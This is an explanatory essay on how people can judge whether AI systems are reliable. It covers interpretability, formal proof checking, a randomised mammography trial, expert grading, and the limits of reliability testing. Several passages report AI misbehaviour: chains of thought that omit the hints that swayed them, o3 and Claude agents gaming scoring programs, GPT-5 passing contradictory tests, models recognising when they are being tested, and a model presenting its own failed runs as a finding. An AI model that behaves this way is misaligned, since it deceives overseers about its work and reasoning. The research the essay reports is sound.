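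Reasoning models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, so it might be a better guide to how they reached an answer than an explanation given afterwards. Another team at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the working mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Working that left out the hint tended to be longer than working that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to be brief.

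These figures do not mean that most of what the models wrote was false. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to solve a long problem that way. If it needs the written steps, they have to contain at least part of the real calculation, so a reader can learn from them.

By late 2026, models had less need to write out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is a poorer guide than that of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to things such as whether the model is about to do harm.

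Pachocki and 14 colleagues at OpenAI looked for the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They measured how well models could reason without a chain of thought and how far models could control what their chains of thought contained. Models that predicted text better before any further training could do more without a chain of thought, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could increase a model's control over its chain of thought, as could training on text that other models had produced. The team calls both measures imperfect, but expects the chain of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. The team did not count disclosed hints, so these results do not update the figures of 25% and 39%.

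### Reading the neurons

Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by studying the calculations inside a model instead of its account of them. For years they thought individual neurons were mostly unreadable. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks used the same neuron for unrelated concepts when they had more concepts than neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the neurons.

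Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the difference to both better tools and newer models.

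A neuron's seemingly unrelated functions may have developed from one another. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone counting the neuron's functions has to decide whether these are one or several, and how weak a response to count. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on such choices and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

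Testing whether a description predicts what a neuron will do leaves less room for interpretation. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A judge model given these descriptions could distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also used descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

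The 95% figure is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that make it fire and 5% of those that don't. In ordinary text, only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out will make the neuron fire, for the same reason that most of the cheques flagged by the bank's examiner were genuine.

Researchers outside Goodfire also found neurons more readable than expected. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own neurons could describe its calculations as compactly as a sparse autoencoder could. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron promoted the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper,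 a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on when the neuron fired had not mentioned "John". Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron can still do different jobs at different times.

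Even if every neuron had a clear label, a decision could still involve too many neurons for a person to follow. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they studied and found that the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that relatively few neurons matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token and the largest about 286,000. At one second per neuron, a person would take about 79 hours to get through a single token in the largest model. Because the reply counted neurons, it did not test Cammarata's 90% estimate, which is about what neurons mean.

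Partial understanding can already be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as programs trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in models. Shone and Dunlap then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the models' answers could have missed this.

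Two leading teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving practical safety problems. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. The Anthropic team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting a model's unstated bad intentions and finding out why a model misbehaved.

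## Checks that carry over to AI

A hospital or software company must decide whether to use a model before researchers can fully explain it, but it can test what the model does. Four checks that people have used on one another already have close equivalents for AI: verifying answers directly, tracking real outcomes, asking experts to grade finished work, and giving more responsibility to those with a good record.

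### Answers that are easy to verify

Tartaglia's answers to cubic equations were convincing because anyone could check them by substitution, without trusting him or knowing his rule. Most modern mathematics is much harder to check. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Anthropic recounts that a prize offer in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question after two months of checking exposed a gap that took him another year to repair.

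A proof checker such as Lean does this work by computer. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first has to define "even", for example by saying that a number is even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. If *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m*, the proof must supply a number that, added to itself, gives *a* + *b*. The number *k* + *m* works, because

*a* + *b* = (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*).

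Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts this step because the rules of addition turn one side into the other. If the author had written *k* × *m* instead, the kernel would have rejected it. The kernel applies the same rules whether the author is a professor or a language model, and regardless of how the author found the proof.

The proof checker Lean needs every step, including those a mathematician would skip, so people expected a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written one in 11 days, working from a known proof. The formal proof contained 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that by November a newer Claude model had built a machine-checkable proof in 30 hours.

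Lean can also check results that AI systems find. One of OpenAI's systems produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. In November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the written proof was 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI had not released it. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions without anyone reading those pages.

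Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose someone wrote Fermat's theorem so that it covered only whole-number exponents greater than 2 and less than 3. No such exponents exist, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it under the name "Fermat's Last Theorem". An author could also add an axiom that assumes the result. Anthropic ruled out both problems in Claude's proof. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

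Fermat's theorem takes one line to state, so a reader can also compare the two versions by eye. Yang–Mills theory needs far more elaborate definitions, and only people who know the physics can judge whether a Lean file describes the theory they have in mind. OpenAI chose the people who made that judgement, so outsiders have less reason to rely on it.

### Proving that software cannot crash

Programmers can use the same method to prove facts about software. They have traditionally done so only for the most critical programs, because the proofs took experts years. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

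Developers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. By the rule of three, a billion inputs without a crash put the failure rate for inputs of that kind below about three in a billion. But an attacker does not choose inputs at random and needs only one that works. Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

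Claude turned the existing fuzz tests into mathematical statements and wrote proofs of them, and another proof checker, Rocq, then checked the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. By comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 60,000-line Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, finished in 2005, as a landmark. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug, in libexpat, let certain inputs make the program write beyond the memory set aside for them.

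EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the conditions of the guarantee. It applies to 239 places where a test starts running a library's code, and assumes a particular kind of processor, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the program will exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers have written into the code). A decompression program that always returned an empty file could satisfy this guarantee if no assertion checked the file's contents. For one compression program in Linux, Claude also proved that the program follows the published standard for its data format, which is closer to what users want.

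People can keep control of what a proof is about while AI does most of the proving. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, used AI agents in 1,595 sessions to build proofs about part of a compression library, but people had the final say on the specifications. For *Verified Implementation of the Next-gen Borrow Checking Algorithm for Rust* (2026), researchers wrote the definitions and theorem statements and worked out a proof of about 100 pages on paper. GPT-6 Astra then produced the Rocq proofs in about two weeks. In both projects, Rocq, which checked the proofs, would have rejected a mistake in the AI's proof, but a mistake in the people's specification might have gone unnoticed.

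### A randomised trial in breast screening

A patient's later health often shows whether a shadow on a mammogram was cancer, which no proof checker can determine. Patients' outcomes also settled arguments about radical mastectomy that surgeons' theories could not. This evidence is most reliable when treatments are assigned at random, because nobody can then improve the results by choosing healthier patients, as surgeons in New York could.

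The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in this way. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for breast screening to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, a program first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 how many cancers were found, and Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 on the cancers that appeared between screenings.

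| | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly changed. But a higher detection rate does not by itself show that women benefited, because some small cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial also followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which appear after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These tend to be more dangerous, and they include cancers that the radiologists missed.

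There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and AI narrowly met that standard.

The trial also reported that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding harmless cancers would raise it too. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. It will take longer to learn whether AI prevents deaths.

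The trial is still strong evidence that this program can save radiologists a great deal of work without making screening noticeably less safe. It used one type of mammography machine in one country, and it paired the program with fairly experienced radiologists, so a hospital that let the program work alone could not rely on the result. Nearly five years passed between the first woman joining and the interval cancer results, long enough for a developer to replace the program several times. A hospital using a newer version has to decide whether it is similar enough for the trial's results to apply.

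### Experts grade the finished work

Many kinds of work have no later outcome as clear as a cancer diagnosis. An employer who wants a good chart or research plan usually asks someone experienced to look at it, much as the cloth merchants of Württemberg inspected cloth before paying.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it uses for employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round that gave six models 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

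In November Epoch tested six models again, including newer versions of the two leaders. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many standard benchmarks. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts.

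Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks can be a poor guide to such work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and they aim to distinguish new models from older ones rather than from competent people. Developers may also train a model for the benchmark, as a school may teach to an exam. Epoch's tasks required models to find the relevant context, use tools and exercise judgement, and the models generally did better when the task was clearly defined. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models. A benchmark that tested only whether the model could write code for an experiment might have missed this mistake.

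An overall index can also hide differences between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. The overall ranking would therefore have misled an employer who needed a programmer. These reasons make a gap like the one in November unsurprising, but they do not show how much each contributed to it.

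Even at 82%, a model's work may be far from good enough for an employer to use unchecked. If a task has ten requirements that must all be met, a model with an independent 82% chance of meeting each one would complete the task properly about 14% of the time. At 65%, it would succeed about 1% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, and some matter more than others, but Hong and colleagues make a similar point about the October results, where Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for changes. Epoch had already removed one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step.

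The main limit of this check is the amount of expert time it takes, which keeps the sample small. With 11 equally weighted tasks, going from complete failure to complete success on one would raise a model's average by nine points. The grades also reflect what one organisation wants, and a written list of criteria may leave out qualities that its staff would recognise but cannot describe. Epoch could not save time by having the models do the grading, because they rated their own output above better work by people.

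### More responsibility for a good record

A guild master could give an apprentice real work because he saw it before the customer did and could correct or discard it. But guilds usually promoted apprentices for completing their years of service, regardless of what they had learned. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose giving AI more responsibility based on its record rather than its time in service. They work for Pheo, a company whose system would manage this process.

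Under their proposal, an AI starts by watching an expert work. It then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, and later drafts that a person must approve before they take effect. Finally, it acts alone, and a person steps in only when something unusual happens. It moves through these stages separately for each skill, so it might send routine letters by itself while a person still approves its advice to clients.

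The main measure is the correction rate, the share of outputs that the supervisor has to correct. To be promoted beyond the first drafting stage, the AI must have a correction rate that is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. If there is a reliable automatic measure of quality, enough outputs must also pass it. A person must then approve the promotion. The system demotes the AI without waiting for approval if the correction rate rises too far or the work becomes too unfamiliar.

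Taken literally, the requirement to improve would bar an AI that never needed correcting from promotion, because its correction rate could not fall. An AI of constant, mediocre quality would meet that requirement nearly half the time by luck, although it would still have to meet the others.

A more serious problem is that the correction rate depends on the supervisor as well as the AI. If 10% of an AI's outputs contain a mistake and its supervisor gradually stops reading them carefully, the correction rate will fall even though the AI is still making as many mistakes.

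| Per 1,000 outputs | Attentive supervisor | Inattentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the AI | 100 | 100 |
| Mistakes the supervisor corrects | 90 | 20 |
| Correction rate | 9% | 2% |
| Mistakes that remain | 10 | 80 |

The AI's correction rate has fallen by more than three-quarters, although the AI has not improved. If the limit were 3%, the AI could qualify for more independence just as its mistakes had become more likely to go uncorrected. This could happen even with conscientious supervisors, because a good record gives them a reason to relax.

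Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness and recommend "periodic seeded checks", in which someone slips known mistakes into the work to see whether the supervisor catches them. The Houston laboratory tested its firearms examiners similarly, with invented cases. If the supervisor in the table caught four of 20 planted mistakes, we could estimate that the supervisor was catching about 20% of all mistakes and that the AI's true error rate was about 10% (2% divided by 20%). With only 20 planted mistakes, however, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 35%. The planted mistakes would also have to be as hard to notice as the AI's own.

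Nobody has yet shown that the promotion rule works. Testing it would require promoting an AI and comparing its later work with its earlier record, which Weber and Taneja's pilot did not do. The pilot measured the quality of answers, as scored by a second AI model, using 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had organised an expert's materials into guidance for the answering model. It fell to 0.930 when the questions moved to a new topic, then returned to 0.957 when the system changed its method.

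### Testing the same system thousands of times

People are hard to test twice because they remember the first test. Hodgson had to hide three glasses of the same wine among others, and researchers waited about seven months before retesting fingerprint examiners. A language model normally keeps no memory of a test after the session ends, unless its developers have added one, so a tester can ask it the same question in 1,000 separate sessions and see how often the answer changes.

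Large tests are also much easier to run on AI. Few surgeons could complete the 30,000 trials needed to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, but a program could read that many stored scans in a short time. The scans must be different, because running one scan 30,000 times would show only whether the program was consistent about that scan. Testers also need to know the right answers, as in the black-box studies of forensic examiners, and obtaining them may cost far more than running the program.

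Testers can also change just one detail of a question. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Mizrahi and colleagues that covered 6.5 million instances. Rewording the instructions changed both the models' scores and how the models compared with one another. Sclar and colleagues found that changes in format alone could alter accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Both evaluations date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how sensitive current models are, but testers can repeat them on any new model.

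The same method can show whether something irrelevant influences a decision. Suppose a company runs the same 5,000 job applications twice through a program that sorts them, and the decision differs in 2% of cases. It then changes only the applicant's name, and the decision differs from the original in 7%. The name probably influenced many decisions, since random variation alone would explain only about 2%. A human recruiter would soon notice the repeated applications and might start to answer more carefully.

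A model can still learn a test's answers if the questions get into its training data. Testers can guard against this by keeping questions private or by changing details that affect the right answer, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem. A model that has only memorised the old answer will get the new question wrong.

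## Where results are not enough to judge an AI

Some failures are so serious that they must happen less than once in a billion uses, and running a model thousands of times does little to show that they are that rare. Good results also become weaker evidence when the model changes, or when its training has taught it to pass the check without doing the work. As models take on harder tasks, the people judging them may be unable to tell whether the results are good.

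### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long engineers would have to test software that lives depend on, such as an aircraft's flight controls. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. If the software fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of at least one failure in ten hours is

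1 − *e*^(−10*λ*) ≈ 10*λ*.

Setting this to 10^−9 gives a rate of 10^−10 per hour, or an average of one failure every 10 billion hours (about 1.14 million years). A failure-free run of that length would still be weak evidence, because software that only just met the target would complete it without failing 37% of the time. By the rule of three, engineers need a failure-free run three times as long to support the target with 95% confidence.

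| Copies running at once | Average wait for one failure at the target rate | Failure-free running needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 3.4 million years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |

Engineers who fix bugs and project the improvement forward still need very long tests, because each remaining bug is rarer than the last and so takes longer to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight target, and finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years.

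Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. *IEC 61508*, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that such tests can rarely demonstrate extremely high reliability.

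AI developers can sometimes do better than the engineers of 1993, because a popular model may have a million copies running at once, but they would have to keep the same model in use for more than three years and notice every failure. Butler and Finelli also accept that testing is feasible for a system that makes decisions slowly but can be tested quickly. If the system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. A program that reads medical scans might come close to these conditions, although somebody would still have to establish the right answer for every scan.

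A more practical approach is to ensure that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 uses, and a separate safeguard misses one such error in 10,000. Together they would let through one dangerous error in every 100 million uses, and testers could support each of the two rates with about 30,000 trials. But multiplying the rates is justified only if the safeguard is no more likely to fail on the cases the model gets wrong than on others.

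### When agreement is weak evidence

Butler and Finelli had the same objection to software that relies on voting. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of a joint failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, the chance could be as high as 1%.

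John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions of a program written by different people fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Exact copies of an AI model have even more in common, so an answer that 1,000 copies agree on may be little more reliable than one copy's answer.

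Different models also share mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often two models will both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the rate is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 1% of false claims. That rises to 4.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to 10% if the models are exact copies. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families helped less than people often assume. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance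 of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared acceptance rose slightly.

Testers can find some of these mistakes without knowing any right answers. They can ask a model separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do this, they have made the same mistake. But a model that gets both questions wrong is consistent, so this method cannot detect its mistake.

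Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a panel of AI judges is worth. With *n* judges and an average error correlation of *ρ*, the panel contains about as much independent evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Their ten judges had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of examples, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth only 1.4. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Near-copies added very little. When the researchers added a second judge that differed from an existing one only in the random numbers used in training, the panel gained the equivalent of 0.11 of a judge.

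A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, were especially likely to share errors.

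Mixing strong and weak models is a partial solution. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But its majority vote was still slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three leading models from different companies (93.3%). The researchers recommend testing a panel on a small set of examples with trusted answers before deciding how to count its votes. Such a test is a black-box study of the panel, and can reveal errors the models share, which their agreement would hide.

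### A new version under the same name

An AI's record may also stop applying when its developer updates the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. A provider can put an updated model behind an existing name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

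An earlier case shows how easily people can misread such a change. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The model had switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime". A test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes would have shown that neither version was much good at telling them apart. The switch could still matter a great deal to a business that relied on the old answers.

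An update can cause new mistakes even when it improves the overall score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flips" for questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The new version corrects 90 of the old one's mistakes but fails 40 questions that the old one got right. The score rises to 850, but 5% of the old version's correct answers are now wrong. The new version may do more damage than the old one if staff have stopped checking those kinds of answer because they were always right.

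Users can repeat their own tests after every update and compare the answers one by one. They also need to allow for how often a single version gives different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Customers can finish these tests before switching if the developer lets them keep using an unchanged version.

A model's record on one kind of task may not apply to another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It warns that AI may not have improved as quickly at other kinds of work. Evaluators can address this by testing the model on the actual work, as Epoch did with its own research tasks, but this is expensive.

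### Passing the check without doing the task

AI has improved quickly at programming and mathematics partly because developers can use the checks for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If the check has a flaw, an attempt that exploits it gets the same reward as a genuine solution. For example, if a programming exercise has five tests, a program that stores the five expected answers will pass, even though it fails on every other input.

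A rare shortcut can soon become the usual method. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 5% of its attempts and the shortcut always passes, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. If the developer trains the model to imitate its successes and nothing else changes, shortcuts will make up about 21% of its attempts in the next round, then 57%, then 87%. The measured success rate rises from 24% to about 89%, although the model has become no better at the task. Surgeons can similarly raise their success rates by turning away sicker patients.

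In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at another. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that the model could see the scoring program in the first set. METR later asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this behaviour, and its answer was no every time. The model could therefore recognise the problem and was not simply misunderstanding the task.

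Later that year, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini built *ImpossibleBench* to measure gaming more directly. They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model that followed the instructions would fail, so any model that passed had followed the tests instead. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of tasks. Real programming tasks seldom contain such contradictions, so this does not mean that 76% of the model's ordinary work was dishonest. Stricter instructions sharply reduced the gaming on some tasks, and so did letting OpenAI's models stop and ask a person for help.

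In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude agents had gamed the scoring in research on training methods. In one experiment, a strong model was supposed to learn mathematics from a weaker model's answers. An agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. The score improved, but it no longer measured learning from a weak teacher. The researchers noticed and disqualified the entry.

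A model can also move away from what people want even when no single flaw is to blame. Spangher and colleagues found that giving more weight to criteria people could state meant losing some of the preferences they could not state, but giving more weight to the unstated preferences did not mean losing the stated criteria. A developer who rewards only a written list of criteria may therefore get work that meets those criteria and still disappoints an expert.

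### Rewarding each step

One possible remedy is to reward the steps of a solution as well as the result. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding steps with rewarding results on school mathematics problems. Rewarding results produced about as many correct answers with less labelling. But getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps, or a trained model that imitated that feedback.

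A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained one model to judge steps and another to judge whole solutions, then had each choose the best of 1,860 attempts at every problem. The model that judged steps chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the other. Step labels also show where a solution went wrong, which a model would otherwise have to work out from a single label on the whole solution.

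Developers then found it hard to reward steps on a large scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied mainly on checks of the final answer to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. It reported that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and to check, and that models learned to game a second model trained to judge the steps. Other researchers had tried to avoid human labelling by scoring each step by how often the model reached the right answer from there. But a model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one. Researchers working on Alibaba's Qwen models reported in 2025 that judge models trained on these scores did worse than those trained on labels from people or from a language model that examined the steps.

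OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that rewarding a model for acceptable-looking reasoning could make the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model was doing. They advised developers to be very cautious about making the reasoning part of what they reward.

The method works better when the written steps are the work, as in a mathematical proof. In November 2025 DeepSeek described a model that learned to write proofs from the judgments of a second model, which looked for errors in the reasoning. A further check assessed whether those errors were real, because a model rewarded for finding errors could learn to invent them. The proof checker Lean avoids most of this difficulty for formal proofs, but few other kinds of work have such strict rules.

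Models can also sometimes distinguish a test from real use. METR's *Notes* reported in November 2026 that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) from tests of ability. When a model recognizes a test, a good result may show little about how the model would have behaved otherwise, as with the sommeliers' leaked examination, so developers also need evidence from real use.

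### When tests become too easy or too expensive

Even an honest result is hard to interpret without a suitable scale. METR measures models by their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

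To measure a time horizon, testers need tasks that a model sometimes fails. When a model can do nearly all of them, its few failures strongly affect the estimate. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a margin of error that ran from 5 to 66 hours (Timothy B. Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). How testers analyze the results also matters more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical model cut the time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% but had less effect on those of older ones.

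Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first to show how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If a 27-hour time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 270 hours in a year. Fifty tasks of that length, at two attempts each, would take specialists around 27,000 hours, and the tasks might be too easy for a new model within months.

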